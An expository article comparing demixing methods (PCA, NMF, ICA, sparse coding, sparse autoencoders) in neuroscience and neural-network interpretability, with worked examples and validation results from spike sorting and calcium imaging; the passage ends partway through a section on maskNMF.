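# Are the features found in policy networks real? Tests from the separation of mixed neural signals

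## One problem in two fields: splitting mixed signals into parts

Demixing splits recorded signals, each a mixture of several causes, into estimates of the separate causes. Neuroscientists need it because their instruments rarely record one source at a time. An electrode picks up every neuron near its tip, and a pixel in a microscope image collects light from overlapping cells. Over several decades, neuroscientists have developed mathematical methods for demixing and experiments that show when to trust the results.

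Researchers in interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks produce their outputs, now apply the same family of methods to the numbers inside those networks. They call the results features and describe them in words, such as "a coin is near" or "this text is in French". Methods also move from interpretability to neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a sparse autoencoder, a method now common in language-model research, that splits the response of a dopamine neuron into one part for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience. Ba then asks whether such components, in both brains and language models, are the true ones.

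### The linear mixing model

The textbook example is a party. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, imagine two people who speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on the distances. The problem is to get the voices back from the recordings alone. In symbols, with a noise term ε that Hyvärinen and Oja leave out for simplicity:

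x = As + ε

Here x is the list of recorded values at one moment, and s is the list of source strengths at that moment. Each column of the mixing matrix A is the footprint of one source, meaning how strongly that source shows up in each recording. Placing the lists for many moments side by side gives the matrix form X = AS + noise.

| Recording | x | One column of A | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode array | Voltage on each contact at one instant | Size of one neuron's signal on each contact | Activity of each neuron |
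| Microscope movie | Brightness of each pixel in one frame | Image of one cell | Glow of each cell |
| Functional brain scan (fMRI) | Signal in each small block of tissue in one scan | Map of one pattern across the brain | Strength of each pattern |
| Network layer | Activation of each unit on one input | Direction of one feature | Strength of each feature |

The table simplifies a little. A neuron's spike has a shape that lasts about a millisecond, so spike-sorting programs fit short waveforms instead of single numbers. Analysts of brain scans often transpose X and look for independent maps instead of independent time courses. In a network layer, ε is mostly whatever the features fail to describe, since a computer reads the activations exactly, without instrument noise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the layer as h = Wf + ξ, where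 ξ stands for unmodelled structure or noise.

The trouble is that both A and s are unknown. For any invertible matrix M,

As = (AM⁻¹)(Ms)

so the mixing matrix AM⁻¹ with the sources Ms fits the recordings exactly as well as the truth does. A demixing method therefore has to add assumptions about A or s that rule out nearly every M.

Some choices of M remain possible under any reasonable assumption, however much is recorded. One is a permutation matrix P, which only reorders the sources, since As = (AP⁻¹)(Ps). Take an illustrative matrix from Hyvärinen and Oja, with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). If the two sources have strengths 1 and 4, the recordings are 2·1 + 3·4 = 14 and 2·1 + 1·4 = 6. Swapping both the columns and the strengths leaves these sums unchanged. The scale of each source is also undetermined. If the first strength is doubled to 2 and its column is halved from (2, 2) to (1, 1), the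 recordings are still 14 and 6.

Component 7 in one run may therefore be component 31 in the next, and calling one component "twice as strong" as another means nothing until someone fixes a scale. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists four things that remain undetermined in a model with noise, even when the theory works: shift, scale, order, and Gaussian noise added to each source. Conventions, such as giving every source a variance of one, settle the first three.

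### What each method assumes

Most of these methods minimise the squared error between the data and a reconstruction, so differences in their results come almost entirely from the constraints they impose. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) states that methods for extracting concepts from networks without labels "only differ in their constraints".

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a few perpendicular directions that keep as much of the variation as possible. For data centred on zero:

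minimise Σ ‖x − AAᵀx‖², with AᵀA = I

*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) presents PCA as the simplest autoencoder, a system that compresses its input and rebuilds it, with Aᵀ as the encoder and A as the decoder. The formula determines only the space that the directions span. By convention, the first component is the direction with the most variance, the second is the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Perpendicular directions are convenient for compression, but the footprints of two neurons in a brain need not be perpendicular.

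Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) drops that requirement and forbids negative numbers instead:

minimise ‖X − AS‖², with A ≥ 0 and S ≥ 0

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative values, so parts can add but never cancel. That suits fluorescence, which cannot fall below zero, and the output of a ReLU, the common network operation that replaces negative values with zero. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) traces the method to Paatero and Tapper in 1994, and its reputation for readable parts to Lee and Seung's work on pictures of faces in 1999. Non-negativity also tends to leave many entries of S near zero. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places NMF between PCA, where nearly every component is active on every input, and K-means clustering, where only one is. NMF has a unique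 solution only if the data meet further conditions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about another. This is stronger than the lack of correlation that PCA delivers. Hyvärinen and Oja give a small counterexample: let a pair of values be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. The two values are uncorrelated, yet whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. To find independent sources, ICA relies on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian (more bell-shaped) than the variables themselves. A mixture is such a sum, so the method searches for the weights w whose output looks least Gaussian. One version is:

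maximise |E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²|, where y = wᵀx has variance 1

The quantity between the bars is the kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian. ICA cannot separate two or more Gaussian sources from each other, because any linear mixture of them also has zero kurtosis.

Sparse coding assumes that only a few sources are active at a time. It allows A to have more columns than rows, and so more sources than recordings. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, write its objective as:

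minimise Σ ‖x − As‖² + λ‖s‖₁, with every column of A of length 1

The term ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths, and λ sets how strongly activity is penalised. The column lengths of A are restricted because of the scale problem above. Without this restriction, the method could lower the penalty by shrinking s and enlarging A to compensate. The usual algorithm alternates between finding the strengths for a fixed A and improving A for fixed strengths. This is slow on large data because each input needs its own optimisation.

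A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that inner optimisation with a formula that it learns once:

minimise Σ ‖x − Aŝ‖² + λ‖ŝ‖₁, where ŝ = ReLU(Wx + b)

This is essentially the loss that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives for the standard version. Later versions often drop the λ term and cap the number of active features instead. For example, Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) decomposed a 768-dimensional layer of the image model DINOv2 with a dictionary of 32,000 directions, at most about eight of them active on each image patch. The one-step encoder is fast, but Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that it is too simple to recover sparse sources as well as full sparse coding can.

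Methods with different assumptions can find similar directions. *ICA Lens* (2026) found that many ICA components of language-model activations were recognisably similar to directions in published SAEs. This mildly supports both methods, since their objectives have little in common beyond the data.

### Policy networks and superposition

A policy network is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to the actions it takes. The observation may be the pixels of a game screen or the camera images and joint angles of a robot. The output is a motor command or a probability for each available move. Layers of units connect the observation to the output. To decompose a layer, researchers run the agent, record the layer's activations at every step, and treat the activations from each step as one x.

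According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), many researchers gave up interpreting units one by one because single units often respond to several apparently unrelated things, in both artificial networks and brains. Such units are usually called polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

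Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in one unit. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the unit's value is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel to zero. This readout captures a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% for p = 0.01. A purely linear readout captures at most 50%, however rare the features are. So a network can benefit from representing features in overlapping directions as long as they seldom occur together and a nonlinearity follows. PCA cannot separate these features, because it returns at most as many directions as there are units. Sharkey and colleagues give that limit as a key reason for the move to sparse dictionaries.

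However, a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular features sit at 45° to two units, each unit responds to both features, even though there are enough units for both and a rotation would align each feature with its own unit.

In late 2026 researchers challenged the case against single units. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped to publish. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined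 what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of one model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%.

That last number generalizes less well than it seems to. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) held the damage at 2.9% across 23 models and counted the neurons needed per word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of 286,000 active neurons is hard to call a short description, even if each neuron has a clear label. All of this evidence comes from image and language models, so it doesn't show how clean the units of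 a game agent or a robot controller are. It does make single units a serious baseline that a decomposition ought to beat.

### Three meanings of "real"

People who call a feature real may mean that it matches a true source, that the method finds it again when repeated, or that the network uses it. Even in a layer with two units, a feature can be real in one of these senses but not another.

Suppose two independent, non-Gaussian sources of equal variance drive such a layer in a game agent, through the same matrix as before. The first, s₁, is the nearness of a hazard, and the second, s₂, is the brightness of the background. The units then hold x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. Suppose also that the next layer computes ¾x₂ − ¼x₁, and the agent uses the result to decide whether to jump. The brightness terms cancel, so the result is exactly s₁.

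With enough data, ICA recovers both sources. The brightness component matches a real source and appears on every run, but removing it changes none of the agent's jumps, so the agent does not use it.

PCA fails differently on the same layer. On a plane with the two units as axes, the hazard column lies at 45° and the brightness column at 18°. The leading principal component lies at 30°, a blend that matches neither source. It explains 95% of the variance, and PCA returns it every time the analysis is repeated on those data. Intervening on the layer does not expose the problem either. Removing this direction changes the jump signal from s₁ to about 0.56s₁ − 0.50s₂, which changes behaviour, so the component appears to matter. But the edited agent now reacts to the background, which the intact agent ignored. The intervention shows only that the network uses something along that direction, not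 that the direction is one of its working parts.

Shi and colleagues grade such claims more finely, on six levels from "some decoder can read this from the layer" to "this account predicts what happens in situations it was not fitted to". They too distinguish identifying a direction from showing what the network does with it.

### Where the two fields differ

Klindt and colleagues observe that different literatures use "source" and "feature" for the same variable in the equations. The equations do not establish whether that variable exists. A neuron is a cell that exists whether or not anyone records it, so a second instrument can in principle record it separately to check whether a component matches it. (This is harder with brain scans, because each block of tissue combines signals from a great many neurons.) For a network, researchers dispute whether there is a true list of features to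 match. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and Klindt and colleagues call the assumption that hidden variables generate the data somewhat controversial, akin to belief in an ideal Platonic reality.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list may well exist. They prove that if a model's representations are sparse sums of well-separated directions, and the inputs are varied enough, then no other equally economical dictionary can describe them. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that these conditions hold, so they tested whether small SAEs find the most common features and larger SAEs keep them, as should happen if true features exist. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger size up to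 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA. These results are good evidence that the features are repeatable, but linking them to true sources depends on the theory, and they do not test whether the models use these features.

Fel and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their 32,000-direction dictionary, because its directions clustered more than the sparse picture predicts and the representation looked partly dense. They propose that concepts may be regions around typical examples, such as a rabbit for the concept "animal", rather than directions. Even if they are right, an SAE can only return a list of directions.

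Networks are easier to study in other ways. A researcher can record every unit without error, whereas an electrode array records only a small fraction of the cells around it. Researchers can also run the same observation through the same network repeatedly, with one feature removed or fixed at a chosen value, and any difference in the output comes from that edit alone. They cannot return an animal to exactly the same state and repeat the moment with one signal missing. With networks, they can also train a second one from scratch or leave one untrained as a control.

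## Spike sorting: checking detected neurons against a second recording

In spike sorting, the sources are neurons, which fire brief electrical pulses called spikes. These pulses fade over tens of micrometres. Each electrode in the brain is sensitive to hundreds of neurons around it, according to *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* (Neto, Lopes and colleagues, 2016). A program called a spike sorter tries to match each spike to the neuron that fired it. It returns a list of units, which is this field's word for components. Each unit is a set of firing times that supposedly belong to one neuron.

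Most current sorters follow the same steps, which *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) tests one by one. The sorter filters the voltage, finds peaks and reduces the waveform around each peak to a few numbers. It groups similar waveforms into clusters and averages each cluster into a template, the typical shape of that unit's spike on each electrode. Then it models the recording as a sum of templates plus noise. This is the linear mixing model again, and it lets the sorter separate two spikes that overlap in time.

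### Three kinds of ground truth

In a paired recording, a second electrode monitors one neuron directly. Neto and colleagues lowered a silicon probe into the cortex of anaesthetised rats, then advanced a glass pipette until it touched the membrane of a nearby cell and picked up that cell's spikes. They had to bring the two instruments within about 100 micrometres of each other without seeing them. They recorded 23 neurons this way from 11 rats. The pipette gives excellent evidence about one neuron at a time, so it can show that a sorter missed or misassigned that neuron's spikes, but not that the sorter invented other units. Any of those may be a real cell that the pipette never touched.

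A hybrid recording is a real recording to which researchers have added spikes at known times. It keeps the real noise, background activity and movement. In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) added artificial neurons to recordings from Neuropixels probes, needle-shaped devices with hundreds of electrodes. They added ten at a time, in many random variations, for a total of 4,800. Kilosort4, the latest version of the most widely used sorter for these probes, detected these neurons more accurately than the older Kilosort2.5, especially when the signal was weak.

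However, the artificial neurons fired at random around a fixed average rate, which real neurons need not do, and their spike shapes did not come from the brain region of the recording. Garcia and colleagues also point out that adding artificial spikes can make the test circular. Probes drift relative to the tissue, so the added spikes must drift too, which requires estimating the motion first. A sorter that corrects for motion by the same method then has an unfair advantage.

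In a full simulation, researchers know every spike of every neuron, so they can also count the detected units that match no real neuron. Garcia and colleagues simulated 500 neurons around a 384-channel probe. They gave four clustering methods the exact time of every spike, but the best method recovered only about 420 neurons. Most of the missed neurons had weak signals. When the simulated probe moved, performance fell sharply, even after motion correction.

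The noise in these simulated recordings is simpler than real noise, and more elaborate simulators rely on cell models built from tissue in a dish, where spikes have different shapes than in a living brain. Garcia and colleagues also built a new sorter, Lupin, from the parts that scored best in their simulations. Lupin clearly beat Kilosort4 on simulated recordings, but on three real ones it found about as many good units as Kilosort4, judged by indirect measures, so some of its advantage was probably specific to the simulator.

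### SpikeForest: ten sorters on 650 recordings

Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) made the broadest comparison so far in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*. They ran ten sorters on 650 recordings with about 35,000 known neurons, using data from eleven laboratories. Nearly all of these neurons are simulated, because a paired recording supplies only one known neuron.

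A sorted spike matches a true spike if the two are at most a millisecond apart. Comparing a true neuron with a unit gives three counts: matches, misses (true spikes without a match) and false positives (spikes in the unit without a match). From these come three scores:

accuracy = matches / (matches + misses + false positives)

precision = matches / (matches + false positives)

recall = matches / (matches + misses)

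For each true neuron, Magland and colleagues take the highest accuracy of any unit, then average these accuracies over neurons. Their main results cover only neurons with a signal-to-noise ratio above 8, meaning the peak of the average spike is more than eight times the typical noise. They warn that the conclusions can depend strongly on this threshold.

No sorter was the most accurate in every group of recordings, but four of the ten were among the most accurate in at least six groups. MountainSort4 did especially well with one to four electrodes, and IronClust with simulated and drifting recordings. KiloSort2 stayed accurate at lower signal strengths than the others, though not for every weak neuron. These rankings date from March 2020, and SpikeForest does not cover more recent sorters such as Kilosort4.

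The difference between real and simulated data has held up better. On paired recordings, precision was generally much lower than recall, so the units contained many spikes that didn't come from the known neuron. On simulated recordings, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues infer that the simulations may not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings. The paired results are also uncertain because they can depend on very few neurons. One set contained 15 known neurons, and only 11 had a signal strong enough for any sorter to detect. A single error on one of them could shift a sorter's average by 0.05 and change which sorter ranked first.

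The published scores also do not penalize a sorter for false units, because they average only the best match for each true neuron. KiloSort2, one of the strongest performers, produced the most false units on the simulated data.

Laboratories without ground truth often judge units by indirect measures of quality, so Magland and colleagues tested three such measures on one simulated study. Signal strength predicted accuracy for units from IronClust, but only firing rate did for units from KiloSort2 and MountainSort4. A measure that predicts accuracy for one sorter can therefore fail to do so for another.

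### Agreement between sorters

Another option for a laboratory without ground truth is to run several sorters on the same recording and compare the results. Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, provide software for this. They define the agreement between two units as:

agreement = matches / (n₁ + n₂ − matches)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of spikes in the two units, and by default two spikes match if they are within 0.4 milliseconds of each other. Suppose one unit has 1,000 spikes, the other has 800, and 720 match. The score is 720 / (1,000 + 800 − 720) = 720 / 1,080, or about 0.67. This is lower than the 90% of the smaller unit's spikes that match because the larger unit's 280 unmatched spikes also reduce the score. Even if all 800 matched, the score would be only 0.8.

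SpikeForest calculates accuracy with the same formula. If the larger unit were the true neuron, there would be 280 misses and 80 false positives, and 720 / (720 + 280 + 80) is again 0.67. Two unrelated neurons that each fire 20 times a second would match by chance on only about 1.6% of their spikes, so chance adds little to the score.

One unit may overlap with several others, so the scores alone don't determine which units correspond. Buccino and colleagues match the units with the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Suppose the first sorter returns units A and B, and the second returns C and D. A scores 0.45 with C and 0.40 with D, while B scores 0.35 with C and 0 with D. Pairing A with C, the best single match, leaves B paired with D, for a total of 0.45. The Hungarian method pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of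 0.75.

Neither of those pairs would count as the same neuron, because Buccino and colleagues require a score of at least 0.5. Conflicts are rare above 0.5, because two units with such a score share more than half of each one's spikes. A unit can't share more than half of its spikes with each of two partners unless the other sorter has assigned many of the same spikes to both.

They ran six sorters with default settings on a 15-minute Neuropixels recording from a mouse, then on a simulated recording of 250 neurons.

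| Sorter | Units, real recording | Units, simulated recording | False units that another sorter also found (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerdingSpikes2 | 210 | 233 | 4 |
| Kilosort2 | 446 | 415 | 4 |
| IronClust | 233 | 283 | 4 |
| Tridesclous | 187 | 189 | 1 |
| SpyKING Circus | 628 | 343 | 2 |
| HDSort | 317 | 458 | 2 |

On the real recording, all six sorters agreed on only 33 units, and at least two agreed on 263. Buccino and colleagues compared these numbers with a total of 2,031 units, which understates the agreement because a neuron that all six sorters find is counted six times in that total. Tridesclous returned only 187 units, so all six could have agreed on at most 187. Still, 33 out of 187 is low, and for most sorters, over half of the units matched none from any other sorter. Two other recordings, one from a retina, gave similar results.

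The simulated recording helps explain the disagreement. Kilosort2 detected 245 of the 250 neurons well, with agreement scores above 0.8, but it also returned 147 false units. Only four of those matched a unit found by another sorter. Almost all of the other sorters' false units also had no match, whereas more than one sorter found most of the real neurons. Signal strength was much less useful than agreement between sorters for telling real units from false ones, since many of Kilosort2's false units appeared to have strong signals.

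Discarding units that only one sorter found removes nearly all the false ones, but it can also remove real neurons that the other sorters weren't good enough to find. With fewer than four sorters, this rule could wrongly reject a significant fraction of the real units, although the best pair, Kilosort2 and IronClust, correctly identified 96% of the false units and 95% of the real ones.

The simulation was a fairly easy test. All six sorters agreed on 139 of its neurons, out of a possible 189, a far higher share than on the real recording. The simulated neurons also fired independently of each other, and the background noise was simple Gaussian noise.

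To check on real data, Buccino and colleagues had two experts clean up Kilosort2's output by hand. Among the Kilosort2 units that another sorter also found, 85% matched a unit the first expert kept, and 90% matched one the second expert kept. Among the units that only Kilosort2 found, the figures were 19% and 24%. This supports using agreement between sorters as a filter, but the experts are a weak standard because they agreed with each other on only 226 of 351 units.

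### False splits and false merges

A false split divides one neuron's spikes between two or more units. Koukuntla, DeWeese and colleagues (2026) report in *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting* that automated sorters do this systematically, because a neuron's spikes change shape in ways the sorters' assumptions often don't cover.

A false merge puts the spikes of two neurons into one unit, often because the cells lie close together and their spikes look alike. Vincent and Economo (2024), in *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data*, describe how this can mislead. Suppose an animal performs a task with two cues, and some neurons respond to the first cue and others to the second. If the sorter merges neurons from the two groups, each merged unit seems to respond to both cues, and an experimenter could publish a finding about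 mixed coding that came entirely from the software.

One-to-one matching alone does not distinguish these errors from invented units. If a sorter splits a neuron of 1,000 spikes into units of 600 and 400, the larger unit is matched to the neuron and the smaller one is left unmatched. For comparisons with ground truth, the SpikeInterface software therefore also checks for weaker overlaps. It labels a unit redundant if it scores above 0.2 with only one true neuron and another unit matches that neuron better, and overmerged if it scores above 0.2 with two or more true neurons. In the simulated recording, Kilosort2 produced 21 redundant units and two overmerged ones.

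In *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) made paired recordings in awake mice and concluded that conventional benchmarks likely overestimate how well sorters perform there. Missed spikes were concentrated in rapid bursts that overlapped with another cell's spikes. The sorters had usually detected these spikes but assigned them to other units, which were so mixed that merging could not cleanly recover them. About half of the false positives probably came from overlaps that the sorter had resolved wrongly.

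That weakens agreement between sorters as evidence. Bursts and overlaps are properties of the recording, and most sorters process it in similar steps, so several could make the same mistake. Saccomano and colleagues add that such structured errors can be mistaken for timing relationships between neurons, which are often what the experimenter wants to measure.

### The refractory-period check

The refractory period, the short time after each spike when a neuron cannot fire again, provides a test that needs no second electrode or second sorter. Vincent and Economo use 2.5 milliseconds for mice. If two spikes in a unit are closer together than that, at least one must come from another neuron. A sorter can group spikes by shape without using the refractory period, so violations are independent evidence of a mistake.

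They are also much rarer than the mistakes behind them. Suppose a unit contains spikes from two neurons that fire independently and at steady rates. Call the refractory period τ, the unit's total firing rate f, and the share of spikes that come from the wrong neuron F. The right neuron then contributes (1 − F)f spikes per second. Each of these creates a forbidden window of length τ on either side, and the wrong neuron's Ff spikes per second sometimes land inside one. The expected number of violations per second is:

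2τ · (1 − F)f · Ff

Dividing by f gives v, the number of violations as a share of all spikes in the unit, so v = 2τfF(1 − F). Solving for F gives Vincent and Economo's formula for this case:

F = ½ (1 − √(1 − 2v / (τf)))

Some studies accept a unit as clean when v is 0.5%. At that level, F is about 5% if the unit fires 20 times a second. If it fires four times a second, F is 50%, so half of its spikes are foreign. A fixed limit on violations is therefore far too lenient for slow neurons.

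Vincent and Economo used a fuller version of the model, which allows for changing firing rates and more than two neurons, to estimate contamination in 12 public datasets. The median unit had between 3.1% and 50% foreign spikes, depending on the dataset. The estimates are fairly reliable for whole datasets but not for single units, because violations are rare. A reliable estimate for a neuron that fires once or twice a second would need hundreds of minutes of recording.

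*Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* notes that the absence of refractory-period violations does not guarantee that the spikes come from a single neuron. The check also misses false splits, because half of one neuron's spikes will have no more violations than the full set.

The check for violations stops being independent once the sorter uses it. Vincent and Economo warn against deleting just the spikes that cause violations, because this makes a unit look clean while most of the foreign spikes stay in it. Discarding whole units is more defensible, and Kilosort2 has an optional step that does this when the violations imply more than 20% contamination. In the simulated recording of Buccino and colleagues, that step cut the false units from 147 to 93 and the well-detected neurons only from 245 to 241. Comparing the output with that of other sorters caught far more of the false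 units.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers who decompose artificial networks can adopt the per-unit error rates, as long as they also count the features that match nothing. The rates require a known answer, which researchers can create by planting features in artificial activations. In a game, they can sometimes use the program's record of where the coin was, much as the pipette records when the cell fired, although this doesn't prove that the network represents the coin's position. Agreement between methods is also useful, and is stronger evidence when the methods differ. Autoencoders retrained from different random starting points share all their assumptions, so they can repeat the same error. The refractory period has no obvious counterpart, since a feature can be active twice in quick succession. The closest substitute is a fact that the decomposition did not use,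 such as a rule of the game or the effect of an intervention on behaviour.

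## Calcium imaging: NMF tested against simulated tissue

Calcium imaging records neurons with a microscope instead of an electrode. Researchers give the cells a protein that glows when it binds calcium. A neuron's calcium level jumps when the neuron fires, so a burst of spikes appears in the microscope's movie as a flash that fades over many frames. One movie can cover hundreds or thousands of cells, but their images overlap, and tissue above and below the focal plane adds haze.

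Ground truth is even scarcer in calcium imaging than in spike sorting. In *Neural anatomy and optical microscopy (NAOMi) simulation for evaluating calcium imaging methods*, Song, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) explain that filming a neuron while an electrode records it is difficult and yields only a few neurons, which tend to be the easy cases because they are in focus, bright and active. The usual alternative is to compare a program's output with cells that people have marked by hand. But people may overlook dim or rarely active cells, and their marks don't show when a cell spiked. In a simulated movie, researchers know every cell and every spike.

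### Constrained NMF

Pasarkar, Kinsella and colleagues (2023), in *maskNMF*, write the usual model of a calcium movie as:

Y = AC + B + E

This is the linear mixing model with C in place of S and an added background term, B. Y is the movie, with one row for each pixel and one column for each frame, and E is noise.

Constrained NMF adds two facts about cells to the usual ban on negative numbers. A footprint has to be sparse and local, which stops a component from joining two cells in opposite corners of the image that happen to fire together. The time course has to behave like calcium, which jumps when the cell fires and then decays. In the simplest version:

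cₜ = g·cₜ₋₁ + sₜ, with sₜ ≥ 0

Here sₜ is the cell's activity in frame t, and g is the share of the glow that remains from one frame to the next. If g is 0.9, a single burst of size 1 gives a brightness of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in successive frames. A faster decay would need negative activity, so the method rules it out.

The program alternates between updating the footprints and updating the time courses, much as sparse coding does with its directions and strengths. Friedrich and colleagues (2017) report in *Multi-scale approaches for high-speed imaging and analysis of large neural populations* that the added constraints make the estimates significantly better than those of plain NMF.

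### When NMF has one answer

Without such constraints, NMF can fit a movie perfectly and still get the cells wrong. Take a movie with two pixels and two frames, and let X be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If I is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), then:

X = X·I and X = I·X

Both products are valid factorisations with zero error. In the first, the footprints are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the two cells overlap on both pixels, but they glow in different frames. In the second, each cell has a pixel to itself, and both cells glow in both frames. Infinitely many solutions lie between these two, such as one with footprints (3, 1) and (1, 3).

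Now add two frames, (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which only one pixel is lit. The overlapping cells can no longer explain the movie, because

(1, 0) = ⅔·(2, 1) − ⅓·(1, 2)

and brightness cannot be negative. In fact, no overlapping footprints will work. The second pixel is dark in the frame (1, 0), and light from different cells can't cancel, so any cell that glows in that frame must have a footprint that misses the second pixel. One footprint is therefore (1, 0), and by the same argument the other is (0, 1). The time courses follow from these, which leaves a single solution up to order and scale.

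David Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave general conditions for a unique factorisation in 2003. The best known, separability, requires every source to have at least one pixel that no other source lights up. They also required the data to show the parts in all their combinations. Separability alone is not enough. In the second factorisation of the two-frame movie, each cell has its own pixel, yet other factorisations fit equally well. The argument above does not need every combination. It works for any number of cells if each has one private pixel and one frame in which only it glows, provided there is no noise and the analyst asks for the right number of components.

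Pasarkar and colleagues note that existing algorithms can find the right cells if they can rely on either private pixels or solo frames. But on the two-frame movie, an algorithm that assumed solo frames would return the overlapping cells, while one that assumed private pixels would return the separate ones.

Cell bodies are compact, and in the movies that Pasarkar and colleagues analysed, a typical one covered 100 to 300 pixels, so it will usually still have some private pixels when a neighbour overlaps it. Private pixels are harder to find on long, thin dendrites that cross many other cells. Solo frames are also hard to find, because each flash fades slowly and other cells fire in the meantime.

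A physical experiment suggests that plain NMF can do well when its sources are distinct enough. In *Demixing fluorescence time traces transmitted by multimode fibers*, Rimoli, Moretti and colleagues (2024) lit 26 fluorescent beads with known time courses and filmed them through a short optical fibre that scrambled their light into overlapping patterns. One bead flickered constantly to imitate background tissue. NMF recovered about 22 of the 26 time courses, with an average correlation of 0.86 to the true ones. The four failures were at the edge of the fibre's field of view or outside it, where the signal was weak. When they set NMF to find more components than there were sources, it returned copies of the same patterns, much like the false splits in spike sorting.

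### How NAOMi builds a movie from known spikes

Beads lack dendrites and are not surrounded by living tissue. Song and colleagues built NAOMi to simulate both the tissue and the microscope. They argue that simple simulators often generate data from the same model being tested, which favors that model.

NAOMi simulates a block of mouse cortex. It lays down blood vessels, places cell bodies around them, and grows dendrites and axons from the cell bodies, with sizes and densities taken from published anatomy. The user supplies a spike train for each neuron or lets the program generate them. From the spikes, NAOMi calculates calcium levels, then the amount of protein bound to calcium, then brightness. It also calculates how the laser beam spreads as it passes through the tissue. Finally, it scans the block frame by frame, shifts the image to imitate brain movement, and adds the random photon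 counts and electronic noise of a real detector.

Song and colleagues compared the result with recordings from mouse visual cortex and found similar distributions of pixel brightness, amounts of fine detail and variance captured by successive principal components. These are summary statistics, so they could match even if the simulated cells' signals mixed somewhat differently from those of real cells.

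They then ran three popular programs on a simulated movie of 20,000 frames, about 11 minutes long. One used constrained NMF, one was Suite2p, and one applied PCA followed by ICA. In the table, a true cell counts as found if a component matched its location and the component's time course had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the cell's true time course.

| Method | Components returned | Distinct true cells found | True cells per 100 components |
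|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained NMF | 1,091 | 303 | 28 |
| Suite2p | 661 | 292 | 44 |
| PCA and ICA | 265 | 137 | 52 |

The remaining components were duplicates, poor matches or artifacts. Constrained NMF returned by far the most components but found only 11 more cells than Suite2p.

Most of the 8,117 glowing objects in the block were too faint to see, or only a dendrite or axon crossed the plane of the image. When Song and colleagues supplied the true footprints and estimated only the time courses, they could recover 415, so 303 is better judged against that number than against 8,117. The two better programs missed perhaps a quarter to a third of the objects that could be recovered. Their more serious problem was the number of extra components.

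Filtering by brightness did not reliably remove these artifacts. Constrained NMF and Suite2p produced bright artifacts at much higher rates than PCA and ICA did. Doubling the simulated laser power raised the number of true cells found to 424, 358 and 264, but it barely changed the share of components that were real and in some cases made brightness a worse guide to which ones were. These figures are for the 2017 versions of the software.

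### maskNMF and the missing background

Some microscopes are designed to put more cells into each pixel. Bessel imaging, for example, records more neurons at once by using a long, thin beam to collapse a thick slab of tissue onto one image. Few pixels then contain only one neuron, and few frames show a neuron active alone.

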